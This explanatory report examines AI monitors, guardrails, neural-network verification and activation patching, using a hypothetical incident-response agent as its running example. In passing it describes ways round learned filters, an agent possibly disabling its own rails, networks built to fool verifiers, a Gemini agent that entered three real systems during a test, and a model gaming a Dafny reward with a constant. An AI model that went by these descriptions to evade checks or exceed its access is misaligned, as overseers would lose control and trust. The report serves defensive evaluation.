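Security engineers use "trusted" differently. *What Is Security Engineering?*, the first chapter of Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* (2020), uses the definition from the NSA, a US intelligence agency. A component is trusted if its failure can break the security policy, and trustworthy if it won't fail. An NSA employee caught secretly selling keys to a foreign diplomat is trusted but not trustworthy.

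Calling a component "trusted" is therefore a favourable judgment in AI control, while in security engineering it means that the company needs to worry about the component failing. Suppose a small language model reviews every repair that the incident-response agent proposes, and nothing else can block a repair. That model may be trusted in both senses. If the company then adds a reference monitor to enforce the approval rule and uses the small model only to write a weekly summary, an AI-control researcher could still call the model trusted. A security engineer would no longer call it trusted with respect to the approval rule, because its failure can no longer let an unapproved repair through.

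The strong agent can also be trusted in the security sense. If it has a password that lets it restart servers without any check, its failure can break the policy, even if nobody is confident of its intentions. Neither meaning of "trusted" implies that a monitor is accurate, since a weak model with no inclination to deceive can still miss a leaked key.

### Rule-derived and learned monitors compared

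| | Rule-derived monitor | Learned monitor |
|---|---|---|
| **Source of the rule** | A formula or state machine that someone wrote | Training examples, written instructions to a model, or both |
| **Input** | Events with defined fields, such as an incident number | Text, actions, written reasoning or internal activations |
| **Output** | Satisfied, violated or undecided | A score compared with a threshold, or a yes or no |
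| **Kind of error** | Wrong or incomplete rule; missing or mislabelled events | Misses and false alarms, even on complete and accurate input |
| **What can be guaranteed** | That the verdict follows from the rule and the recorded events | No single verdict; only estimated error rates on cases like those tested |
| **What changes when the monitored model changes** | Nothing, if the tools and event records stay the same | The error rates may change, so the threshold needs checking again |

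A rule-derived monitor can have a very strong guarantee. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that a program detects every case of the faults it defines, with no false alarms. Most monitoring tools in use have no such proof, but separate programs given the same rules can still agree, as the three tools that checked the STAC chains did. The two learned monitors that scored reasoning about code agreed far less, with a correlation of 0.62.

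Rule-derived monitors are also better at keeping track of order over a long run. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, found that language models judged such rules less accurately as the relevant events moved further apart and the number of rules grew. If an agent repairs incident B when its only approval, from 400 events earlier, was for incident A, the approval monitor will report the violation every time. A learned monitor may well detect it, but isn't guaranteed to. A learned monitor may also lack the input it needs. *AgentLTL* (2026) gives an example in which two runs of an agent produce the same correct answer from different histories, so a monitor that reads only the answers can't tell which run followed the procedure.

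A learned monitor can recognise problems that nobody has expressed as events. It might catch a reworded password, or flag that the agent is about to wipe the wrong database under a valid approval, which the approval rule permits. Engineers could write a rule for the database case once they had thought of it, but a learned monitor has some chance of catching the problem before then.

Some rules need both abilities. Alamdari and colleagues use a language model to label what happens at each step and a program to check the order of the labels. With the program, even small labelling models matched or outperformed the strongest language models working alone. The program's checks are still only as reliable as the labels. If the model mistakenly labels "looks fine to me" as an approval, the program will accept the next repair.

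A second language model is a weaker check than it may seem if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends measuring how far the two models' errors overlap, and says that a judge is most useful when it reads evidence the agent didn't use. For the incident-response agent, that could be the approval register rather than the agent's summary of it.

The same paper recommends setting thresholds on the agent's own outputs, which is difficult when harmful actions are rare. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, a company would have to review about 520,000 actions to find as many real cases as Anthropic's 52. Most companies will have to rely on synthetic cases after a change of model, and should say so when they quote a miss rate.

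## Judging what a guardrail blocks

Companies use "guardrail" for both rule-derived and learned monitors, and for much else. *The SMART+ Framework for AI Systems* describes guardrails as "technical, procedural, and ethical boundaries", which also include limits on training data and review by a person. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail more narrowly, as an algorithm that reads a language model's inputs or outputs and decides whether and how to act on them to reduce a risk. This definition excludes review by a person. A buyer can't learn from either definition whether the incident-response agent can still restart a server without approval.

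### Six kinds of guardrail

The easiest kind to add is an instruction in the prompt. The company writes "never repair a server without approval for that incident" at the top of the model's prompt. Only the model applies this instruction, so an unapproved repair goes ahead if the model misreads it or believes a false approval. *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey, counts such instructions as guardrails, but it overstates their effect when it says that they "force" models to keep to the limits.

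A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting limits embedded rails, because they are part of the model and its users can't easily change them. Training might make an agent cautious about destructive commands in general, but the agent can't learn from it which incidents have an approval today.

An input or output classifier is a separate model that labels messages. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) describe an early one from Meta in *Llama Guard*. They were dissatisfied with existing tools for moderating online content, which applied a fixed policy and didn't distinguish between a user who asks for something harmful and a model that supplies it. Llama Guard is a small language model that receives a list of forbidden categories, a conversation, and an instruction to judge either the user or the agent.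 It answers "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word serves as a score. After "unsafe", it lists the categories the message violates. A company can change the list without retraining the model, because the list is part of the input.

Its successor, Llama Guard 4, works much the same way and also accepts images. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 default categories, such as violent crimes, privacy and self-harm. None of them covers an unapproved repair. The company could write its own category, but the classifier would also need the approvals as input.

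NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, lets developers script parts of a conversation. A language model reduces each user message to a short label, such as "ask for restart". If the label matches a script, the toolkit takes the next step from the script, such as asking for an approval number. Otherwise the language model chooses the next step, so the script doesn't apply to a restart request that gets an unexpected label.

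NeMo Guardrails now has separate rails for user input, retrieved documents, dialogue, tool calls and output, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. Input and output rails are the most common, so a vendor could truthfully say that its agent uses NeMo Guardrails even if no rail checks the agent's tool calls.

An authorisation check sits between the agent and its tools and decides whether each call may run. The strictest form is a reference monitor, but vendors also sell simpler checks as guardrails. UiPath's *Custom guardrails* describes fixed rules that developers attach to individual tools, with conditions for calling in a person. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes how to enforce NeMo's rails at a gateway for tool calls, so developers define them only once.

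Organisational and legal limits include staff policies, contracts and laws. They give people a reason to configure the agent properly and a basis for acting against those who don't, but they can't stop a tool call.

The table applies each kind to the example agent's two rules.

| Guardrail | Repair without approval | Secret in a report |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Discourages it | Discourages it |
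| Trained refusal | Discourages it at best | Discourages it |
| Input or output classifier | Usually has no effect, because it reads messages and not tool calls | Can stop a report if it recognises the secret |
| Scripted dialogue | Can stop it only if the agent has no way to start a repair outside the script | Can stop it only if the script fixes what the report contains |
| Authorisation check | Can stop it | Can stop a report that contains the exact text of a stored key |
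| Organisational or legal limit | Discourages it; an audit may report it later | Discourages it; an audit may report it later |

### Five questions to ask in order

A product's name rarely shows which row of the table it belongs in, and some products combine several rows. Readers can work out what a guardrail can stop by asking five questions. The order matters because good answers to the later questions don't help if the approvals never pass through the guardrail.

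1. What does it inspect? *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a language model that checks each tool call before it runs. The checker receives the user's request, up to 20 earlier steps, the full proposed call and a description of the tool. If a manager approved the repair 25 steps ago, the checker may never see the approval. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a detector for attempts to hijack a model, reads 512 tokens at a time, or a few hundred words. Developers have to split longer texts, and an attack that straddles two segments might look harmless in both.

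2. Does every action pass through it? The same question applies to everything that can influence an action. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that tool results skip the input rails and that the toolkit trusts them by default. If an attacker writes "this change is approved" in a log file, the agent will read it unchecked. NVIDIA recommends output rails as a remedy. But the output rail in its example looks for offensive or harmful text, which an ordinary restart command doesn't contain.

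3. Can it block the action before it takes effect? A filter on the agent's closing report runs after the server has restarted. It also helps to know what follows a block. In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, a blocked call ends the run. *StepGuard* (2026), a learned guard for tool calls, instead sends feedback to the agent so that it can try something else. That is more useful during an outage, but it also gives the agent more chances to find a call that the guard wrongly allows.

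4. What happens when it fails or times out? The checker in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* refuses the call if it crashes, takes too long or returns an invalid answer. Engineers call this failing closed, and they call the opposite, letting the call through, failing open. The choice is awkward for an incident-response agent because it works when systems are already broken. If the approval register is down too, failing closed prevents even approved repairs. The company might accept that for repairs and let read-only diagnostics continue.

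5. Can the agent or user switch it off? In NVIDIA's example, two settings in the developer's code turn the input and output rails on or off. An agent with permission to edit files on the machine that runs the guardrail might be able to change them. A user can defeat a prompt instruction with no access to any file, simply by persuading the model to ignore it.

### Guardrails as safety-critical software

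Dong and colleagues argue that developers should build guardrails as carefully as engineers build safety-critical software. They point to industrial standards for cars and aircraft, under which a team moves through specification, design, implementation, integration, verification, validation and release. They reviewed Llama Guard, NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI, and found that these tools provide basic infrastructure but no systematic way to build a satisfactory guardrail.

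Much of the difficulty is in specifying what to block. The word "guns" might be a warning sign in most products, but a crime prevention tool has to allow it. Requirements can also conflict, as when a filter declines every sensitive question and makes the product useless. The toolkits apply each rule independently, and Dong and colleagues found it unclear how the toolkits would handle conflicting rules. Dong and colleagues want a team from several disciplines to work out and justify the requirements for each setting.

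The proposal calls for verification that goes beyond attack testing. It cites a scale of guarantees from 0 to 10, on which common attacks reach level 1 and methods with statistical guarantees reach levels 7 to 9. Theguarantees it calls for would cover all attacks "within a permissible perturbation limit", meaning a bound on how far an attacker may alter the input. An agent that turns a password into a riddle makes much more than a small alteration, so this part of the proposal seems much less promising for filters on free text than for an approval check.

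Recent practice follows the proposal only in part. It has probably moved furthest on specification, because some newer guard models work directly from a written policy. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes one that learned to reason from a policy to a judgment by matching the decisions of human experts. With an internal version, OpenAI can update its policies faster than it could retrain a classifier. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers ready-made policies for this model, so developers don't have to write policies from scratch.

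Developers also publish tests, which are a form of verification. In OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt oss safeguard*, the larger model was 46.3 per cent accurate when applying several policies at once. An answer counted as correct only if every label was right, so accuracy on any single policy was at least that high and probably much higher. *ToolSafe* (2026) tests guards both on individual tool calls and inside working agents, where it measures resistance to attack and how many harmless tasks the agents still complete.

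Each of these tests compares a guard with labels or policies that someone has already chosen, so none of them is validation. A company could install a guard that applies OpenAI's policies perfectly and still have no protection against the wrong repair.

### Whether a learned filter deserves the name

Critics say only a check outside the model enforces anything. In Help Net Security's *Stop watching what AI agents say and start watching what they do*, Ariel Assaraf, chief executive of the software company Coralogix, says a system prompt can describe a boundary but can't enforce one. His example is a Gemini agent in a cybersecurity test. A configuration error gave it internet access, and it entered three real systems before it identified the mistake and stopped. Assaraf says the test lacked network isolation, a list of permitted targets, limited credentials and an independent authorisation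 check. His company builds such controls, so he has a commercial interest in the argument, but any one of them might have stopped the agent however it interpreted its task.

The example is good evidence against relying on prompts. It is weaker evidence against learned filters, because a classifier placed between the agent and its tools is also outside the agent's model and can refuse a call. Assaraf would probably still object, because he defines a hard guardrail as "one the model cannot reason around", and an agent might be able to word a request so that a classifier accepts it.

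Defenders reply that many harms, such as threats, misinformation and reworded passwords, have no fixed form that a program could look for. OpenAI argues that reasoning guards are more flexible and depend less on the details of their earlier training, which can justify the extra computation and delay. Dong and colleagues' definition also includes learned filters, because it requires only that the algorithm can lead to enforcement. They add, however, that Llama Guard's reliability is not guaranteed.

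How much a learned filter enforces therefore depends on its error rates. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models. PolyGuard-8B, one of the few that balanced the two kinds of error well, missed 9.58 per cent of the harmful prompts and flagged 9.11 per cent of the harmless ones. But an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 9.58 per cent chance of getting through, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 63 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9042¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure could be higher or lower, but a single miss rate understates the risk from a persistent attacker.

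Other models had less balanced errors. Llama Guard 2 and Google's ShieldGemma models flagged harmless content much more often than they missed harmful content. The most damaging attacks in *TRACE* encoded the prompt, for instance by shifting every letter along the alphabet. Detection can also vary by language. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) tested guard models on 669,280 requests for misinformation, all of which the researchers considered unsafe. One model flagged fewer than 10 per cent of the requests in Igbo, while the rates in other languages often exceeded 30 to 50 per cent.

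A filter can make fewer errors when it sees more of the exchange. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of guardrails against attempts to make models ignore their limits, found that the same guard raised fewer false alarms when it read the request and the answer together than when it read only the request. Adding a second layer can also help. Rebedea and colleagues tested NeMo's moderation rails with GPT-3.5 Turbo, now a very old model. The model alone blocked 93 per cent of harmful requests. With rails on both input and output, the system blocked nearly 99 per cent, but it also blocked 2 per cent of helpful requests. Rebedea and colleagues still advise developers not to rely on the toolkit alone for safety.

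Most of these tests concern what people ask a chatbot, so they provide little evidence about unapproved repairs. *StepGuard* is more relevant because it examines all 575 mistakes its guard made on several benchmarks. Of the 307 false alarms, 43.6 per cent were harmless uses of sensitive tools, which would include a properly approved restart. Of the 268 misses, 17.5 per cent involved the boundaries of authorisation or privacy, and another 17.5 per cent involved what a tool does. These are shares of the mistakes, not error rates, but they suggest that a learned guard would struggle with the approval rule, both blocking approved actions and allowing unapproved ones.

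In some systems, a model writes the check instead of making each decision. *guardscope* (2026) describes GuardAgent, which turns a safety request into code that checks another agent's actions, and ShieldAgent, which extracts rules from policy documents. A person can review such code or rules before the agent starts work, which isn't possible with a classifier's judgments. Without this review, a mistranslated rule will produce the same error every time it applies.

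For the incident-response agent, the approval rule needs an ordinary program that reads the register, since the register already records approvals and a learned filter would only add errors. No such record shows whether a report contains a reworded secret. But sending a report is also a tool call, so the company can run a learned filter at the same checkpoint and hold any flagged report until a person has read it. That filter would be a guardrail even by a fairly strict standard, because every report would have to go through it before being sent, but it would still miss some reworded passwords.

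## Judging what has been verified

The incident-response company now has an approval check for repairs and a learned filter for reports, and it might tell customers that it has verified both. Under the Singapore Consensus glossary, almost any comparison with a specification justifies that word. In AI work, "verified" and its relatives cover at least five kinds of comparison:

| Use | What it compares | How the result can still mislead |
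|---|---|---|
| A verified program or network | A mathematical model of the system with a formula, for every allowed input | The formula omits a requirement, or the running system differs from the model |
| A verified benchmark | Test items with their task descriptions, using human reviewers | The reviewers overlook flawed items |
| A learned verifier | An answer with patterns that a model learned from graded answers | The model accepts some wrong answers |
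| A verifiable reward | An answer with a stored solution or a set of tests, using a program | The program accepts answers that nobody wants |
| A language model that replies "VERIFIED" | An answer with the model's reading of its instructions | The model may approve nearly everything |

### Proving that a network meets a formula

A neural network can be treated as a function f that turns a list of numbers x into another list f(x). Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, give the usual form of the problem:

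∀x ( P(x) → Q(f(x)) )

For every input that meets the precondition P, the output must meet the postcondition Q. A verifier searches for a proof of this or a counterexample, which is an input that meets P but whose output does not meet Q. If it finds neither, it returns "unknown" or runs out of time.

Suppose the company trains a tiny network to decide whether a repair needs a second approval. The input x₁ is the number of servers the repair affects, in hundreds. The input x₂ is the level of traffic relative to normal, so 0 means normal, 1 means double and −0.5 means half. The network computes:

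h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ − h₂ + 0.75

The agent must get a second approval whenever y is above 0. The engineers want to prove that it always needs one when a repair affects 100 to 200 servers and traffic is between normal and twice normal. P is therefore "x₁ is between 1 and 2, and x₂ is between 0 and 1", and Q is "y > 0".

A verifier can pass the whole input ranges through the network instead of trying inputs one at a time. Since x₁ + x₂ lies between 1 and 3, so does h₁. Since x₁ − x₂ lies between 0 and 2, so does h₂. So y is at least 1 − 2 + 0.75 = −0.25. This bound is below 0, so it doesn't prove Q, but it doesn't provide a counterexample either. It is lower than the true minimum because it combines the smallest h₁, which requires x₁ = 1, with the largest h₂, which requires x₁ = 2.

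Splitting the range of x₁ in half reduces the problem:

| Range of x₁ | Range of h₁ | Range of h₂ | Lower bound on y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | −0.25 |
| 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 2.5 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 1.5 to 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 2 | 0.25 |

The two halves cover the whole region and y is at least 0.25 in both, which proves Q. This method is called branch and bound. The best current tools combine it with bounds that track how each value depends on the inputs. In this example such a bound would be exact, because y equals 2x₂ + 0.75 throughout the region and so never falls below 0.75.

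### Inputs outside the region

The proof doesn't cover a repair to 100 servers when traffic is at half its normal level. In that case x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −0.5, so y = 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.75 = −0.25, and the agent goes ahead with a single approval. The proof is still correct, because P excludes low traffic. But if the company makes most of its repairs at night, when traffic is low, the proof covers few of them.

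Many published proofs concern local robustness, which means that small changes to one particular input don't change the network's classification. For an input x and a radius ε:

∀x′ ( ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε → class(x′) = class(x) )

P is now the condition that x′ is within distance ε of x, and Q is the condition that both inputs get the same class. The proof covers only the network's behaviour inside that small region, so the same statement would be true of a second network that matched the first there and gave opposite answers everywhere else. The formula also compares the network's outputs only with each other, so a network can satisfy it while giving a photograph and every input near it the same wrong class.

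Engineers would prefer to verify a network for all the inputs it will receive in use. Cordeiro and colleagues explain that those inputs usually have no precise mathematical description, so people approximate them with small regions around known examples. ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, is an exception because its five inputs are physical measurements. One of its properties is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. This property covers all such situations, including ones that no training example contains.

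Verification is harder for text. For a benchmark called safeNLP, researchers reworded sentences, converted each version into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around the versions of each sentence. Verifiers then checked whether a small classifier gave the same, correct label to every point in a box. A new rewording can fall outside the box, and a counterexample inside it may not correspond to any real sentence. So a proof of this kind for the company's filter would not rule out a reworded password getting through.

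### VNN-COMP 2026 and its wrong answers

Developers of these tools compare them each year at VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that 11 teams submitted tools, and they list 13 tools in the results. The main track had 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

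A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets 0 if it gives no answer. One wrong answer cancels 15 correct ones, so a tool that guesses gains points on average only if it is right more than 93.75 per cent of the time (150/160).

Eight of the 13 tools still had wrong answers on the main track:

| Tool | Recorded wrong answers | Place in the main track |
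|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 4 |
| nnenum | 58 | 11 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 9 |
| ACT | 10 | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 | 12 |
| CORA | 1 | 6 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 1 |

The count of wrong answers includes both false proofs and cases where a tool claimed a violation without supplying a valid counterexample, and the published totals don't separate the two. Agate's developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled its counterexamples. NeuralSAT (86) and nnenum (54) got most of their wrong answers on safeNLP, so each tool may have had one specific fault.

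The count can also miss false proofs. For most problems nobody knows the right answer in advance, so a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample. To help detect false proofs, some benchmarks include problems with known answers or hidden counterexamples. α,β-CROWN, the overall winner, gave its one wrong answer on a benchmark that its own team had proposed and that used hidden counterexamples.

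A high ranking is weak evidence that a tool is sound. NeuralSAT solved 963 problems in the safeNLP benchmark correctly, but its 86 wrong answers brought its score there to −3,270 points. The organisers recorded this as 0, and NeuralSAT still came fourth overall.

Even in this competition, an entry in the "verified" column isn't always backed by a proof. SobolBox samples inputs, searches for extreme outputs, and can report that a property holds if those outputs show no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound". Another entrant, NNV, includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Ladner and colleagues name machine-checkable proofs as a long-term goal. Such proofs would let the organisers check a result without relying on the tool that produced it.

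### How a proof and a counterexample could both count

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, so earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated conditions by no more than a small tolerance. Suppose a network's lowest output is 0.00005, the property is "y > 0" and the tolerance is 0.0001. One tool proves the property, while another submits the input that gives 0.00005, which counts as a violation because the output is within 0.0001 of 0. The organisers could mark both answers as correct even though they contradict each other. In effect, the tools had solved two slightly different problems, one without the tolerance and one with it.

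In 2026, the organisers required every counterexample's input to meet the original conditions exactly. They then ran the network on that input with fixed software and checked the output. If the output broke the property exactly, the counterexample counted as correct, and any tool that claimed a proof lost points. According to Ladner and colleagues, if the output broke the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received full points, but the result couldn't be used against a tool that claimed a proof. In borderline cases, two tools can therefore still contradict each other without either being penalised, although the organisers no longer treat the borderline counterexample as settling the question.

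### Proofs about real numbers and networks that round

The reference software used in the competition also rounds its results. Most verifiers treat a network as computing with exact real numbers, but deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates the difference with short sums. The expression 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ equals 1 in exact arithmetic and in double precision, but 0 in single precision, which cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1. The result can also depend on the order of operations. In double precision with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Hardware that runs operations in parallel may change their order from one run to the next.

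An attacker can use such a sum as a switch. The network behaves well when the sum is 1, as in the verifier's mathematics, and badly when it is 0, as on the customer's machine. Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the precision or order of operations in this way, and misled every verifier they tested. They distinguish theoretical soundness, which concerns the exact network, from practical soundness, which concerns the deployed one. Running the verifier at higher precision doesn't help, because the verifier still analyses the exact network.

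How much this matters depends largely on who made the network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examined a formally verified certifier that uses exact arithmetic. The certifier uses a number L that limits how quickly the gap between two classes' scores can change as the input changes. It certifies an image if the winning class leads every other class by more than L × ε. For example, with L = 5 and ε = 0.3, a lead of 2 is enough, because the gap can't change by more than 1.5.

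Murray found false certificates for three ordinarily trained image classifiers, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. His search found none among the test images at the radii people normally use, such as 0.3 for handwritten digits.

Murray then changed the digit classifier's weights to add a million to every value in its last hidden layer and subtract the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel out, and L stays the same. In single precision, the large numbers cause rounding errors that remain after the subtraction. Accuracy fell only from 98.40 to 98.33 per cent, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of those, Murray found another image within the certified distance that the network classified differently. The same method produced 370 false certificates, or 7.9 per cent, for a classifier of colour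 photographs. These figures are minimums because the search can miss cases.

Rounding is probably a minor risk at normal radii for a company that trains its own small network with standard methods. The risk is greater for a company that downloads a network from a stranger, because the stranger chose the weights. Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding could move the outputs and require a larger lead. His new certifier rejects every certificate that his searches had refuted, and it still certifies nearly as many images on most of the networks he tested. Its theory has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies the theory does not.

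### SWE-bench Verified

The "Verified" in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known coding benchmark, means that people reviewed the test items. In each item, a model has to fix a reported fault in a real Python project, and the fix is scored with hidden tests. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 items from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers independently reviewing each item, and kept 500. The reviewers looked for unclear descriptions and tests that would reject a correct fix. In the Singapore vocabulary this is validation, because the reviewers were checking whether the tests were the right specification.

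OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit published that February. OpenAI's model o3 had attempted the problems in 64 independent runs, and the auditors selected 138 that it didn't solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4 per cent, or 82 problems:

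- In 49 problems, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentioned.
- In 26 problems, the tests checked for things that the description didn't ask for. One came from a code change that fixed three faults, but the description covered only one of them.
- The other 7 problems had miscellaneous faults.

The 59.4 per cent applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which it chose because a model often failed them. A test that rejects correct answers makes failure more likely, so faulty problems were bound to be over-represented. If the other 362 problems had no faults, the rate for the whole benchmark would be 82 out of 500, or 16.4 per cent. The true rate could be higher. The selection was also poorly suited to finding tests that accept a wrong fix, because a model would tend to pass those problems.

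The audit also found that models had been exposed to some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of certain problems or their official fixes. A model that has memorized the official fix may pass by using the function name that the problem doesn't mention, while an equally good fix written from scratch fails. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but according to the news site NeuronFeed, a later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30 per cent of that benchmark's 731 public tasks.

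The 2024 review removed many bad items. Three people reviewed each item, but at least 82 faulty ones remained, so "verified" here means that people looked for certain faults and removed the items where they noticed them.

### Learned verifiers and automatic rewards

A learned verifier is a model trained to judge whether an answer is correct. Developers can use it to choose the best of several answers or to decide whether an agent should try again. Its false-accept rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

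Suppose a verifier accepts 95 per cent of right answers and 10 per cent of wrong ones. As with a monitor's alarms, the reliability of its approval depends on the base rate, here the number of right answers in every 1,000:

| Right answers among the 1,000 | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 855 | 10 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
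| 100 | 95 | 90 | 48.6% |

An output that the verifier approves is almost certainly right if the task is easy, but only slightly more likely to be right than wrong if the task is hard. A sound checker would have 0 in the last column of every row. The false-accept rate may also rise on unfamiliar tasks, which would make the bottom row worse.

Sometimes a developer gives this job to a language model with no special training for it, telling it to check an answer and reply "VERIFIED" if it finds no mistakes. How informative that reply is depends on the model's error rates, which the developer may never have measured. One model that Clark and Katz tested as a judge approved nearly every translation, right or wrong. At its error rates, about 76 per cent of the approved translations would be wrong, compared with 77 per cent of all the translations.

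A verifiable reward is a training reward that a program can compute on its own, for instance by comparing a final answer with a stored solution or by running tests on code. A reward can be verifiable even if the check is incomplete. The language model that earned full marks for a Dafny task by returning a constant did so even though the proof checker worked correctly. Faulty tests like those in SWE-bench Verified would also penalise correct code if a developer used them as a reward.

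Training can also raise a check's false-accept rate. It rewards the wrong answers that the check accepts, so the model may produce more of them. A rate measured before training may therefore be too low for the trained model.

### Whether to reserve the word for sound checkers

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026) argue for a strict standard in *Position*. Accuracy is an average over many answers, but a user wants to know whether a particular answer is right, which even 99.9 per cent accuracy does not establish. Their example is Sudoku, where a puzzle can be hard to solve but a program can check a finished grid almost instantly. SATNet, a neural solver, solved 98.3 per cent of puzzles with 31 to 42 digits given, but only 3.2 per cent of puzzles with 17 to 34 given. A program that checks the rows, columns and boxes is equally reliable on both sets.

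Their evidence concerns models that solve puzzles, so it doesn't show how quickly learned verifiers get worse. They also limit their argument to tasks with firm rules that someone can write down, where checking takes little work compared with solving and mistakes have serious consequences. Even then, the checker needs the right input. If a neural network misreads a digit in a photo of a puzzle, the checker can certify a solution to the wrong puzzle.

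Reserving "verified" for agents that come with a proof can also help prevent misunderstandings. A customer who has heard of verified software may assume, as a formal-methods researcher would, that a verified agent has such a proof. A developer who has run tests can describe that work just as well with "tested".

On the other hand, the wider use is already established in systems engineering, and many requirements for AI systems have no formula for a sound checker to use. Nobody can define every sentence that reveals a password, so under the strict rule no filter for reworded secrets could be called verified, however thoroughly the company had tested it. The strict rule also suggests a certainty that proofs don't always provide. The false certificates that Murray found came from a certifier that had its own formal proof.

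The wider use of "verification" seems acceptable if the writer always names the method and the thing checked. The word alone is misleading because readers will guess the method, and many will assume the strongest one. The approval rule meets all of Kong and colleagues' conditions, so the company can aim to write "we proved that the dispatch code sends no repair without a recorded approval for that incident". For the report filter, it could write "we tested the filter on 1,000 reports, and it missed 1 of the 10 that contained a secret".

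## Judging claims about a model's internal mechanisms

A vendor might say that it has "verified that the model checks for an approval before it proposes a repair". This is a claim that some components inside the network detect an approval and others use the result to decide whether to propose a repair. Interpretability researchers test such a claim by stating which components compute what, then changing or replacing activations to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. A proof about a network's outputs, by contrast, need not depend on how the network produces them.

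### Activation patching on a small network

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) uses a small example that also suits simpler methods. A network receives three numbers, here from 0 to 9, and should answer "true" if the first or the second is above 3. The hypothesis describes four parts:

- A computes whether the first number is above 3.
- B computes whether the second number is above 3.
- D answers "true" if A or B does.
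- C also feeds into D, but has no effect on the answer.

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the usual procedure, which looks like this for part A:

1. Choose two similar inputs with different answers, such as (5, 0, 7), which gives "true", and (1, 0, 7), which gives "false".
2. Run the network on (5, 0, 7) and save A's activation.
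3. Run it on (1, 0, 7), but overwrite A's activation with the saved one.
4. Check the answer. If the hypothesis is right, it changes to "true".
5. Repeat for the other parts. Patching C should change nothing.

The result shows that A's activation is sufficient to restore the answer "true" for this pair of inputs. To test whether it is necessary, researchers patch in the other direction, from a "false" run into a "true" one. If they replace A's activation on (5, 6, 7) with its activation on (1, 0, 7), the answer stays "true" because B still detects the 6. Someone who ran only this test might conclude that A does nothing.

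Heimersheim and Nanda explain that the opposite problem occurs when an answer needs both A and B. Restoring either one alone has no effect, so the test for sufficiency misses both. Real language models have redundant parts too. Attention heads move information between positions in a text, and if researchers disable certain heads, backup heads can take over. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70 per cent of the lost effect.

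For example, researchers might run a language model on "The Louvre is in" and "The Colosseum is in", patch activations from the first run into the second, and measure how the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" change. Both inputs are in English and about landmarks, so the experiment can find parts of the model that distinguish the landmarks but not parts that recognise English.

### Causal scrubbing on the same network

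In a second network, A outputs "true" only if the first number is above 3 and the second is not, while B and D work as before. Both networks give the correct output for every input, and patching A from (5, 0, 7) into (1, 0, 7) gives the same result in both. The hypothesis is true only of the first network, but this patching experiment can't distinguish the two.

Causal scrubbing tests the whole hypothesis at once by making every kind of replacement that the hypothesis says is harmless. One round might go like this:

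1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 6, 7). The correct answer is "true".
2. The hypothesis says that D's result depends only on whether either number is above 3, so pick another input for which this is true, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For (8, 0, 4), A should answer "true". Replace its input with one whose first number is also above 3. A supposedly ignores the other two numbers, so choose them at random. This might give (4, 9, 1).
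4. B should answer "false", so give it an input whose second number is 3 or less, such as (2, 1, 6).
5. Give C a random input.
6. Let D combine the results, and compare its answer with the correct answer for the reference input.

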